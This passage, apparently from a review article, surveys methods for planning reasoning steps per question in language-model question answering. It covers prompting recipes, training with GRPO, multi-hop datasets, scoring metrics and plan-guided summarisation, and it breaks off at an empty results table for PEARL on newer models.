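# Planning the reasoning steps separately for each question in language-model question answering

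## What it means to plan the reasoning for each question

Question answering is the task of producing a correct answer to a question written in ordinary language. A language model, a program that has learned from large collections of text to predict what comes next, can write the answer straight away, or it can first list the steps to take and work through them. Planning the reasoning for each question means choosing steps to suit that question instead of using the same steps for every question. Whether planning makes answers more accurate or less prone to hallucination (false or unsupported statements presented as fact) depends partly on where the model gets its information and partly on how researchers measure the result.

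Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, distinguish three versions of question answering. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, it can search an outside collection of information, which they liken to an open-book exam. In their own closed-book version, it has only the information stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models did better on the closed-book version, but models also produced realistic-looking false answers when uncertain.

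*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined a model's stored knowledge with retrieval, which fetches outside passages for the model to read. Replacing the collection of passages updates what the system can answer. Passages help some models more than others. In *NanoKnow* (2026), all the small models tested were far more accurate with a relevant passage than from memory, but on average the relative gain shrank as the models grew. So there is no single right setting even for the first step, deciding whether to look anything up.

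### Early recipes

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put examples with written-out reasoning, usually eight, before each new question. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On one-step problems, it raised the success rate only slightly or lowered it. The technique has since become standard, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

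In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples from the prompt. They added the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", to questions from twelve datasets, then used a second prompt to extract the answer from the model's response. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The steps that the model writes depend on the question, but the model does not state them separately before it starts on them.

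*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that makes planning a separate stage. The model first splits a problem into easier subproblems, then solves them one at a time, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. For one word problem, the first stage produced the question "How long does each trip take?", and the answer, five minutes, went into the prompt for the original question. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 74.0% with this method and 31.8% with chain of thought. The subproblems in this task differ from question to question, but the model splits every list the same way, following hand-written examples that break a list into progressively longer sublists.

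Press and colleagues introduced Self-Ask in 2022. As *The Prompt Report* (2024) describes it, the model first decides whether the question needs follow-up questions. If so, it writes and answers them before answering the original question. Press and colleagues had found that models often get both halves of a two-step question right but the whole question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of examples on which this happens, and confirms that newer models still have it.

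Plan-and-Solve comes closest to writing a new plan for each question, though it uses the same prompt every time. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked 100 arithmetic problems that a model had attempted with "Let's think step by step". They found 7 calculation errors, 12 missing steps and 27 misunderstandings of the problem. Their replacement prompt begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. With text-davinci-003, it raised average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, with added instructions to extract the variables and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%, so the detailed instructions added more than the plan did. The plan may have added little because misunderstandings were the most common error, and a plan can supply a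 missing step but repeats any misreading it is based on.

### The plan as a separate quantity

These recipes differ in what they hold constant, and probability notation makes the difference exact. Let q be the question, c the context (a document or retrieved passages, possibly nothing), z the plan, r the reasoning and a the answer. Then

P(z, r, a | q, c) = P(z | q, c) · P(r | z, q, c) · P(a | r, z, q, c)

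The left side is the probability that the system, given q and c, produces this plan, this reasoning and this answer. The right side is the product of the probability of the plan, the probability of the reasoning given the plan, and the probability of the answer given both. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not planning helps, but it is useful for showing where systems differ. A fixed template uses the same plan z for every question, so the first factor is always 1 and only r and a depend on q. When the system plans for each question, z can also depend on q, and the choice of plan becomes a separate source of error.

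One model may produce all three parts, or a planner may write z and hand it to a separate solver. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) includes separate prompts for planning and execution. The planning prompt forbids the model to execute any subtask, and the execution prompt covers one subtask at a time. Since the planning prompt contains only the question, the first factor in this case is P(z | q), and the plan cannot reflect any document left out of that prompt. Other systems mix the stages. *iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2026) describes methods in which the plan for each step depends on the reasoning so far, so the plan can change as results come in. The plan z may list entities, select a strategy or lay out a series of operations.

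An invented example shows the factors at work. A company's annual report gives revenue of 400 million last year and 440 million this year, and research spending of 50 million and 58 million. Did research spending grow faster than revenue? A suitable plan would be:

1. Go to the section with the financial results.
2. Find revenue and research spending for both years.
3. Compute the growth rate of each.
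4. Compare the two rates.

The reasoning carries out these steps. Revenue grew by 40/400, or 10%, and research spending grew by 8/50, or 16%, so the answer is yes. If the third step had instead been to compute each increase in money, the reasoning would have correctly produced 40 and 8, but the answer would have been no because of the error in z.

A question about who signed the report needs different steps. The model has to find the signature page and read off the name. A template for growth rates is useless here because there is nothing to calculate. A vaguer template ("find the relevant passage, then reason from it") fits both questions but gives little help with either.

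Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, measured this trade-off on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into stacks. On 261 problems of a very simple type, GPT-4 solved 3.8% from the bare question and 5.0% with "Let's think step by step". It solved 51.3% when given examples of a procedure that works for any Blocksworld problem, and 59.3% when given examples written for exactly this type. Accuracy still dropped sharply once the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. GPT-4 is now an old model. These results support using steps that fit the problem, but people wrote those steps by hand for a type of problem they already knew, whereas per-question planning leaves the model to work out the steps.

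### Training a model to plan

A prompt can draw out a plan, and training can make a model write one without special prompting. Supervised fine-tuning is further training to reproduce example outputs. For planning, each example joins a question and its context to a plan, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and training reduces the quantity

−log P(z | q, c) − log P(r | z, q, c) − log P(a | r, z, q, c)

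The three factors reappear here as penalties. The first term pushes the model towards the example's plan even if a better plan existed, so the result depends heavily on who or what wrote the examples. Chen and Niu also believe that models struggle to learn from written plans because plans for different questions are so numerous, varied and prone to mistakes of detail.

Reinforcement learning needs no example plans. The model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) applies this to decomposition, using a prompt that tells the model to split a maths problem into more than three subproblems without solving it.

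A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. For each question the model produces a group of attempts, and attempt i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of that attempt (r without a subscript still means the reasoning), and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and only the first of four attempts at the annual-report question is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The first attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training makes the first more likely and the rest less likely. If three attempts had been right, each would have received +0.58 and the single failure −1.73, because the rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage in absolute value.

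When all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a particular problem with tasks that are too easy or too hard. The method is still in use, and *MDP-GRPO* (2026) takes it as the baseline to improve on.

The formula gives the whole attempt a single advantage, so training makes its plan, reasoning and answer more or less likely together. On a yes-or-no question, an attempt that compares the wrong quantities but correctly guesses "yes" gets the same reward as one that compares the growth rates, so training also reinforces the bad plan.

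### Questions that take several steps

Planning helps most when a question takes several steps to answer, which is why so many experiments use multi-hop questions, whose answers require joining two or more facts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 of them, written by crowd workers from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. What the model needs to plan differs even within this dataset. Some questions depend on a bridge entity. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, the model must first identify him as Thom Yorke. Others compare two things that the question names. The model receives either ten paragraphs, two of which are relevant, or the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Moving from the first setting to the second cut the 2018 baseline's F1, a score for word overlap with the reference answer, from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions.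 On comparison questions it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7, because those usually name both articles.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions built from templates and the database Wikidata. One of its four question types is mixed, with questions such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Every question comes with the chain of facts that leads to its answer. The templates are a drawback for research on planning because a model trained on these questions could learn to recognise the template and its usual steps, which is easier than planning for a new kind of question.

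A more general worry is that a model can skip the reasoning steps and guess the answer. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p. It then gets all k steps right with probability at most p^k, which is about 0.66 for p = 0.9 and four steps. If it can guess the last step correctly 70% of the time without the others, guessing is more accurate than working through the steps. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) make this argument in general form in *MuSiQue*, and they designed their dataset to block such guesses. They chained single questions together and discarded pairs in which a trained model could answer the second question with the first answer hidden. About 25,000 questions of two to four hops remained. To answer one of them, a model must find when Napoleon occupied the city where a woman's mother died, and the woman is identified only by the style she brought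 to court. The steps are to identify the woman as Marie Antoinette, her mother as Maria Theresa, the city as Vienna and the year as 1805.

MuSiQue also supplies these steps for every question. Researchers can give them to a model as an oracle, the best available plan, to see how much better planning could improve its answers. The dataset is still in use, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on its 2,417 answerable development questions. Just over half of those have only two hops and 405 have four, so an average score may not show how well a model handles the long chains.

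### What the scores count

The usual scores for short answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for shared words. It is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter" and the model writes "5th Earl of Exeter", then exact match is zero, but P is 1, R is 4/6 and F1 is 0.8.

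Exact match can therefore reject good answers. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, they found that only 62% were actually wrong. Another 20 were correct but worded differently from the reference answer, 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and the remaining 17 were responses to questions that made no sense without their original context. A system that plans its reasoning can lose points this way if it phrases its answers more fully, even if it makes no more mistakes.

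Neither score distinguishes faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy, and the term "hallucination" tends to cover failures of both. An output is faithful if the supplied document supports it, and accurate if it is true of the world. Suppose the invented annual report contains a misprint and the company really spent 54 million on research, a rise of 8%. The answer "yes, 16% against 10%" would then be faithful but false. A model that had learned the true figure elsewhere and answered "no" would be accurate but unfaithful.

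*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows that reading a passage and recalling facts can be largely separate abilities in a language model. Its models learned from anonymised text, which kept them from storing facts. Without a passage, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 1.9% of SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 39.7% for an ordinary counterpart. With a passage, confidence was a better guide to correctness in the models trained on anonymised text.

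Such confidence matters for abstention, where a model declines to answer instead of guessing. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while another answers 75, gets 68 right and 7 wrong, and declines 25. The first is slightly more accurate overall, but the second makes far fewer false statements, and a system that declined every question would make none. Researchers therefore need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, since a fall in hallucination may only mean that the planned system answers fewer questions. A second version of MuSiQue tests abstention by pairing answerable questions with unanswerable ones.

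### A fair baseline

A system that plans usually writes more text than one that doesn't, often calls the model more times, and may have had training that the baseline lacked. Any of these can raise accuracy even if the plan itself doesn't help. Wang and colleagues tested prompts on GSM8K by sampling ten answers per question and taking a majority vote. The longer version of their planning prompt scored 73.7% and the plain step-by-step prompt scored 70.7%, a difference of three points. The difference would have been 17 points if the planning prompt's majority vote had been compared with a single answer from the plain prompt, which scored 56.4%. The three-point comparison uses the same number of samples for both prompts but doesn't control for their length.

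Other early experiments controlled for part of the difference. Wei and colleagues had the model write dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation it needed. Accuracy was about the same as without any reasoning, which is evidence that extra output alone does not explain the gain, although an equation is shorter than a chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues gave their chain-of-thought baseline eight examples to make up for the longer least-to-most prompt. The baseline's accuracy on twelve-word lists rose to 38.4%, still far below the 74.0% for least-to-most. But the baseline still had only one call per question, while least-to-most made a separate call for each sublist.

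For a fair comparison, researchers who fine-tune a planner also need to fine-tune the baseline on the same questions and worked solutions, with only the plans removed. If they use reinforcement learning, the baseline should get as many questions, attempts and updates as the planner. At test time, the planner's word count should include the plan, and the baseline should be allowed the same total for reasoning or extra attempts.

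## Plans that list entities or questions before the text is written

Before most of the prompting methods above existed, summarisation researchers had begun training models to plan. Their plans list what the text will mention, such as names or questions to answer, rather than the steps needed to work something out. Most of this evidence concerns summaries and long answers, so only some of it applies to questions with short answers. But many of the experiments test the effect of plans by fine-tuning the same model on the same material with and without them, and several edit or replace the plan to see how the text changes.

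### Entity chains

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, put a list of entities in front of every summary in the training data. This entity chain gives the names, dates and numbers in the order they appear in the summary. For two sentences about the film *Frozen*, the chain is Frozen and Disney, then Princess Anna, Kristoff and Snow Queen Elsa. Software extracts the entities, so nobody has to write plans by hand. The model, a version of Google's summariser PEGASUS, learns to write the chain and then the summary. In the earlier equation, the chain corresponds to the plan, and the summary to the reasoning and answer. A researcher can also edit the chain and have the model write the summary from the edited version.

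Fine-tuning with chains made the model's choice of entities more like that in the reference summaries. The F1 score for matching entities rose from 49.9 to 53.2 on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries run to about four sentences, and from 53.5 to 54.6 on XSum, whose summaries are single sentences. But the XSum summaries did not become more faithful to the articles. Human raters scored faithfulness from 1 to 5 on two groups of 50 articles, and the average went from 4.20 to 4.22 in one group and from 3.15 to 3.11 in the other. This is largely because only 62,700 of the 204,000 XSum training examples had chains that appeared entirely in the article, so the model learned to plan names and numbers that the article did not contain.

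A chain makes entities that are not in the source easy to find and delete. In one example, an article reports that the football club Walsall has signed a defender called Leahy from Falkirk. The model planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and wrote that Liam Leahy had signed a two-year deal. "Liam" and "two" were not in the article, so a program deleted them, and the model then used the shortened chain to write that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer". According to the reference summary, the player was Luke Leahy and the contract was for two years, so the program had removed one false detail and one true one. It could not check "free transfer" because that is not an entity.

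Narayan and colleagues tested this deletion step on a model with extra pretraining on chains. For articles whose reference summaries contain unsupported entities, the share of the model's entities that appeared in the article rose from 36% to 75%. This score was bound to rise because the step deletes unsupported entities. Human ratings are better evidence, and they rose only from 3.31 to 3.53. When the researchers also trained the model only on examples with fully supported chains, the rating reached 3.85. This was significantly better than either system without chains, but not significantly better than using the deletion step or the cleaner training data alone. For articles whose reference summaries contain only supported entities, the deletion step changed the rating from 4.13 to 4.09, and no two systems differed significantly.

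Supplying the chain from the reference summary as an oracle raised ROUGE-L on XSum from 39.8 to 52.2. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference, and the oracle chain gives the model some of the reference's words, so the result overstates what better planning could achieve.

### Question-answer blueprints

An entity chain can name Ford and 1969 without saying how they are connected. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, replaced the chain with question-answer pairs, which do state the connection. One of their reference summaries explains that Shelby American built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968, that Ford built it in 1969 and 1970, and that the name returned after 2005. A question-writing model produced 18 pairs from this summary, and three filters reduced them to four:

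1. The first filter answers each question again and discards the pair if the new answer differs. It removed a pair that gave 1970 as the last year in which Shelby American built the car.
2. The second splits the summary into short claims and keeps, for each claim, the question whose answer comes last, because new information usually comes late in a sentence.
3. The third selects pairs that together cover the words of the summary with little repetition.

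In one of the remaining pairs, the question is who built the car from 1969 to 1970 and the answer is "Ford". All the pairs come from the reference summary, not the source, so a blueprint can repeat any statement in the summary that the source doesn't support.

The researchers fine-tuned LongT5, a model with 3 billion parameters, to use the blueprints in different ways. The global variant writes all the question-answer pairs and then the text. A multi-task variant writes only the answers before the text. The iterative variant writes the pairs for one sentence, then the sentence, then the pairs for the next. This shortens what the model has to write in one pass, which was limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). For summaries of television episodes, a blueprint and summary together average 598 words, while the summary alone averages 127.

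They measured faithfulness with a classifier that judges whether each sentence follows from the source (entailment). The table gives the percentage of sentences that passed.

| Dataset | No plan | Global | Answers only | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe (long answers to search queries) | 82.5 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| WikiCatSum (openings of Wikipedia articles) | 56.1 | 60.6 | 52.1 | 64.4 |
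| SummScreen (television episodes) | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 20.8 |

The iterative variant had the highest factuality score on every dataset, although the classifier still rejected about four in five of its sentences about television episodes. Human judges, who rated informativeness and fluency, did not clearly prefer it. On AQuaMuSe, they ranked the unplanned model best in 49% of comparisons and the iterative variant best in 30%. On SummScreen, they ranked the unplanned model best in 42% and the iterative variant best in 44%. They did not rate faithfulness to the source, so the factuality result depends on the classifier.

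Narayan and colleagues then deleted question-answer pairs whose questions the source could not answer and had the model write from the rest. This raised the iterative variant's score on SummScreen from 20.8 to 24.1. Limiting the model instead to one pair per sentence, without checking the pairs against the source, raised the score to 24.8. Some of the benefit of deleting pairs may therefore come from simpler sentences with fewer claims.

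A person can also edit a blueprint. In *Text-Blueprint*, a web demonstration by Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023), users can remove question-answer pairs or add their own questions. For "Why is the sky blue?", the first pair in the model's plan was wrong even though its answer appeared in the source documents, so a program that checks for words missing from the sources would probably have kept it. Once the user removed the pair, the error disappeared from the text. The researchers left quantitative testing of human edits for later work. Others have used similar question plans to guide web searches.

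Blueprints helped less with descriptions of tables. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints*, fine-tuned small versions of the multilingual model mT5. In English, blueprints raised a learned score for faithfulness to the table from 0.513 to 0.523. Across all the languages, the score fell from 0.552 to 0.542 with translated blueprints and to 0.525 with English ones. Translation had introduced mistakes into the training blueprints, and the models did not follow their blueprints closely.

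### Answers with citations

In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained models to plan a long answer as a list of questions, one per sentence, and to cite the retrieved passages that support each sentence. In one version, the model writes the questions itself. In the other, a separate model first attaches five questions to every passage, and the answering model copies its plan from these, which ties each planned question to a passage that should answer it.

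On AQuaMuSe, the cited passages entailed 72.6% of the sentences from a model without a plan, 74.2% with written questions and 74.4% with copied questions. People who checked answers to 50 queries judged 46.9% of sentences fully supported without a plan, 49.4% with written questions and 58.3% with copied questions. The last figure was significantly higher than both of the others. The copying model also received the questions attached to every passage as extra input, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage comes from planning.

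The researchers next tested the version that writes its own questions on ALCE, a benchmark that includes ambiguous questions, requests for explanations and questions whose answers are lists of entities. People judged 88.1% of its sentences fully supported, against 76.5% for a simple ChatGPT system from 2023. But its average score for correct answers was 17.3, against 24.4 for ChatGPT. Both results are possible because an answer can cite its sources properly and still leave out what the question asked for. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the citations were better because their model was trained on text with citations, while ChatGPT saw only a few examples in its prompt. They did not test a model with the same training but no plan on ALCE, so the result cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the plan.

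### A test on stories

Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, found no significant benefit from planning. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on SummScreen and on SQuALITY, a set of short stories with four human-written summaries each. Documents in both datasets average about 7,600 tokens. SummScreen has 3,673 training episodes, while SQuALITY has only 50 training stories.

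The researchers tried question-answer plans, event plans and a combination of both. An event plan is a numbered list of short sentences, such as "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, wrote the event plans for training from the reference summaries. For each type of plan, the researchers trained one model to write the plan and then the summary, and another to write plans and summaries as separate tasks. The second model writes its summary without a plan at test time, so any improvement would have to come from learning to plan during training.

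No plan type was reliably better on the automatic scores. On SQuALITY, ROUGE-L was 23.4 without a plan, between 23.8 and 24.3 with separate tasks, and about 20 when the model wrote the plan first. The best system differed across three measures of faithfulness. Two of the researchers therefore read five of the stories and checked the summaries by hand. The table gives their results as percentages.

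| System | Key events covered | Claims supported by the story | Plan points used in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 46.8 | 75.3 | – |
| Question-answer plan first | 36.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Event plan first | 43.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 |
| Combined plan first | 37.7 | 71.3 | 97.8 |
| Question-answer plan, separate task | 56.4 | 78.4 | 14.0 |
| Event plan, separate task | 57.0 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Combined plan, separate task | 64.1 | 77.4 | 64.8 |
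| Claude's event plan supplied | 74.2 | 84.6 | 87.8 |

The models that first wrote an event plan or a combined plan followed it closely, but the plans contained hallucinations about as often as the summaries did. Because the plan and summary shared a limit of 768 tokens, a long plan sometimes left room for only a short summary, which helps explain the low coverage. With only five stories, differences of a few points between systems mean little.

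In the last row, the model used Claude's event plans instead of its own. Its coverage was 10 points higher than the next-best system's, and its faithfulness was 6 points higher. Compared with using its own plans, coverage rose from 43% to 74% and faithfulness from 74% to 85%. This is an oracle test, because Claude's plans drew on reference summaries that no working system would have. Supplying the plan also left more room for the summary, so better planning may not account for all of the extra coverage.

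Summaries still contained hallucinations even when the plans were good. In a check of 20 of Claude's plans, fewer than 2% of the points were wrong, yet about 15% of the claims in the summaries written from such plans had no support in the story. The model must have introduced most of those errors while writing the summary. Grenander and colleagues saw it follow the plan and then add invented material.

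### Why the results disagree

The two studies' results on television episodes agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the 2022 study by Narayan and colleagues, the global and answers-only variants scored 8.5 and 9.6 on SummScreen, compared with 8.4 without a plan. Only the iterative variant did much better. Grenander and colleagues concentrated on the designs that had gained little. They also tried planning event by event, but abandoned it after poor results and published no figures. They did not report an iterative test with question-answer plans.

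Length alone cannot explain the disagreement, since Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, got better results with plans on long government reports. Without any training, they prompted a model to pick out the important sentences, then gave it the document and those sentences in a separate call and told it to summarise only the selected content. With Qwen3-8B, the score on SummaC, which tests whether the source entails the summary's sentences, rose from 48.0 to 65.7. When the model selected sentences and wrote the summary in a single call, SummaC fell to 46.5. Separate calls had hurt the LongT5 blueprints in 2022, perhaps because that planner had to write questions and answers, whereas this one mostly had to find sentences in the document.

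Genre may account for some of the difference. Government reports usually state their findings outright, while viewers have to infer much of a television plot from dialogue. But Du and colleagues found a benefit on meeting transcripts, which are also dialogue. They raised Qwen3-8B's FactScore, the percentage of individual facts in a summary that the source supports, from 81.6 to 86.3.

Plans can fail with large models too. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, prompted GPT-4.1 to plan summaries on eight datasets that included news, conversations, scientific papers and novels. Without examples in the prompt, average SummaC fell from 34.1 to 29.5 when the model first wrote an outline, and to 32.1 when it first wrote and answered questions. AlignScore, another automatic measure of factual consistency, fell from 72.2 to 60.3 with the outline and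 62.1 with the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse in the Grenander study when the prompt asked it to plan before summarising.

The choice of metric explains more of the difference in results. When Yuan and Zhang added two examples to the prompt, both kinds of plan still lowered SummaC but now raised AlignScore, from 57.6 to 60.6 with one and 62.7 with the other. On the government reports, the plans that raised Qwen3-8B's SummaC by almost 18 points raised its FactScore only from 90.0 to 91.1. Plans from LexRank, a 2004 algorithm that picks out central sentences without a language model, raised SummaC to 59.0 but lowered FactScore to 88.7. Plans made of source sentences may keep the summary closer to the source's wording, and SummaC scores may depend more on that closeness than on accuracy. In the Grenander study, Claude's plans lowered AlignScore from 52.4 to 50.0 even though the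 human readers found more of the claims supported.

Human checks therefore deserve more weight than the automatic scores, even though they cover few documents. The clearest human-rated improvements came from deleting unsupported entities and training on cleaner examples, from copying questions attached to the source passages, and from giving the model plans written by Claude. None of these improvements came from the model's planning alone.

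### What carries over to short answers

The most transferable idea is to check the plan against the source before using it. Suppose a model has to find when the singer of Radiohead was born, and its plan names Thom Yorke. A program can confirm that the retrieved passages mention him. Finding his name doesn't establish that he is the singer, so the check would miss an error like the one in the plan about the blue sky. The check is impossible in closed-book question answering, where there are no passages to search.

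Other benefits depend on the length of the text. A summary can leave out a doubtful detail and still be useful, as when the sentence about Leahy lost the length of his contract. If the question had been how long the contract was, deleting "two" would have removed the whole answer, and the system would have had to abstain or look elsewhere. Choosing what to cover accounts for much of the gain from Claude's plans, but it also matters less when the question already determines what the answer must contain.

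Question-answer blueprints are also limited for short questions because they contain answers, so the model has to get the facts right while it is still planning. For a question such as who built the Shelby Mustang in 1969, the model has to answer the question to write the blueprint, so planning doesn't solve the original problem. The pairs can be more useful for a multi-hop question, because each can record an intermediate fact, but an error in an early pair can spoil every later step. None of these experiments measured whether blueprints improve exact match or F1 on multi-hop questions. The plan swaps do show that changing a plan can change the text, and researchers use the same method to test whether a chain of thought determines the answer.

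## Plans built from reading operations on long documents and tables

A plan made of operations, unlike a question-answer blueprint, lists only what to do, such as finding an event in a story or counting the rows of a table. A model or program adds the facts later, when it carries out each operation. *PEARL* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to long documents, and *Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to tables. Both systems prompt existing models without training them. PEARL writes its whole plan before the model reads the document, while Chain-of-Table chooses each operation using the result of the previous one.

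### How PEARL plans and reads

PEARL uses GPT-4 in three stages. The first makes a list of actions that suit the questions in a particular dataset. The researchers wrote seven actions by hand, including SUMMARIZE and FIND_REASON. They then gave GPT-4 training questions one at a time and asked what new actions would help answer each. For instance, GPT-4 produced FIND_MISSION from the question "What is the alien's mission?" This gave 407 actions, some duplicates or too specific, and the full list exceeded GPT-4's limit of about 8,000 tokens. GPT-4 then merged and generalised the actions in two further rounds, leaving 81.

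In the second stage, GPT-4 receives a new question, the 81 actions and some example plans, and writes a plan in the form of a short program. Each line names an action and its arguments, which can be the document, a phrase or the output of an earlier line. One of the paper's examples is the question "Why does Simon look for a bottle of aspirin?" Slightly simplified, the plan is:

1. aspirin_event = FIND_EVENT(document, "look for a bottle of aspirin")
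2. aspirin_reason = FIND_BEHAVIOR_REASON(document, aspirin_event)

GPT-4 has not seen the story at this point, so the plan's probability is P(z | q). A simple program checks the plan's format and sends any error messages back to GPT-4 for correction. For 4 of the 1,000 test questions, GPT-4 never produced a valid plan, so the system answered directly.

The third stage carries out the plan with a separate prompt for each line. Each prompt contains the whole story, the definition of the action and the results of earlier lines. For the first line, GPT-4 returned a summary of the event, which takes place at the beginning of the story and involves Simon, a private investigator. The second prompt included this summary, and GPT-4 replied that Simon had a severe hangover from drinking too much Marzenbräu beer.

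The model might well have found the hangover with a direct prompt too. The method should matter more for a question such as which part of the final scene best connects to the opening conversation. The plan for that question is to find the conversation, summarise the final scene and then relate the two, which are at opposite ends of the story.

### What PEARL gained

Sun and colleagues tested PEARL on 1,000 questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand tokens long. People had already rated how much of the text each question requires, and 698 of the questions need a large part of it. GPT-4 wrote each answer without seeing the options, then matched it to an option in a separate call. Three people also matched 50 of the answers to options, and they agreed with GPT-4 about 83% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

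| System | Needs much of the text | Needs little of it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.3 | 79.1 | 68.8 |
| Chain of thought | 65.9 | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| PEARL | 70.9 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
| PEARL, plan written but not carried out | 67.3 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| PEARL, example plans not refined | 67.0 | 78.8 | 70.6 |

PEARL's gain of 4.2 points over a direct answer is statistically significant, and it comes entirely from questions that need much of the text. For those rated as needing the most, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.4%. In one story, the direct answer gave a character called Dan Merrol six wives because six names appear. PEARL correctly gave him one wife, taking account of a later revelation that the names were memories from the donors of parts of his brain. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% on questions that ask for an exception, such as which of several things is not a reason for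 an event, but it fell from 78% to 67% on 49 questions about numbers.

The plan alone accounts for little of PEARL's advantage. When GPT-4 received the plan but not the results of carrying it out, it was not significantly more accurate than when it answered directly. The advantage could therefore come from reading the story several times, which the baselines did not do. PEARL processed 4.4 times as many prompt tokens as direct answering, and Sun and colleagues did not give the baselines extra attempts to compensate.

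Another of their tests is better evidence that the list of actions helps. They replaced almost all the actions with one that carries out any written instruction. GPT-4 could still work through the story in several steps, but its accuracy on questions that need much of the text fell to 64%, the same as when it answered directly. A list of 140 actions also did worse than the list of 81.

PEARL also used answers from the training data, which the baselines did not. GPT-4 wrote most of the example plans, and the researchers ran each one on its training question and had GPT-4 revise it until the answer was right. Without this refinement, overall accuracy fell by 2.4 points. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on the same 1,000 questions when it could see the options, so the benefit of PEARL applies to written answers and not to the original multiple-choice test.

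The researchers also read 40 of PEARL's wrong answers. A bad plan caused 7 of them, while in 22 the plan was sound but GPT-4 carried it out incorrectly. In another 5, the answer was right but GPT-4 matched it to the wrong option. The other 6 were too vague to match or depended on seeing the options. One bad plan, for a question about whether the tone of a passage shifts, compared only the beginning with the end, so it missed the changes in between. In a typical execution error, GPT-4 counted three adult characters with speaking roles when there were two.

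People who checked a sample of the plans judged more than 97% of them correct, though they had not read the stories. Their most common complaint was unnecessary steps, which they found in about 10% of plans. They also found that some plans blurred the meaning of the question. One plan was to weigh the pros and cons of living in a story's universe to decide whether it would be fun, and a checker objected that something can be positive without being fun.

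### PEARL on newer models

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *PPA-Plan*, retested PEARL with three newer but smaller models. They used QuALITY, yes-or-no questions from ConditionalQA and a synthetic dataset called LongReason, with inputs of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. ReAct chooses each action after seeing the results so far, and in this test it chose from the same list of actions as PEARL. PPA-Plan is their repaired version of PEARL.

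| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | PEARL | ReAct | PPA-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
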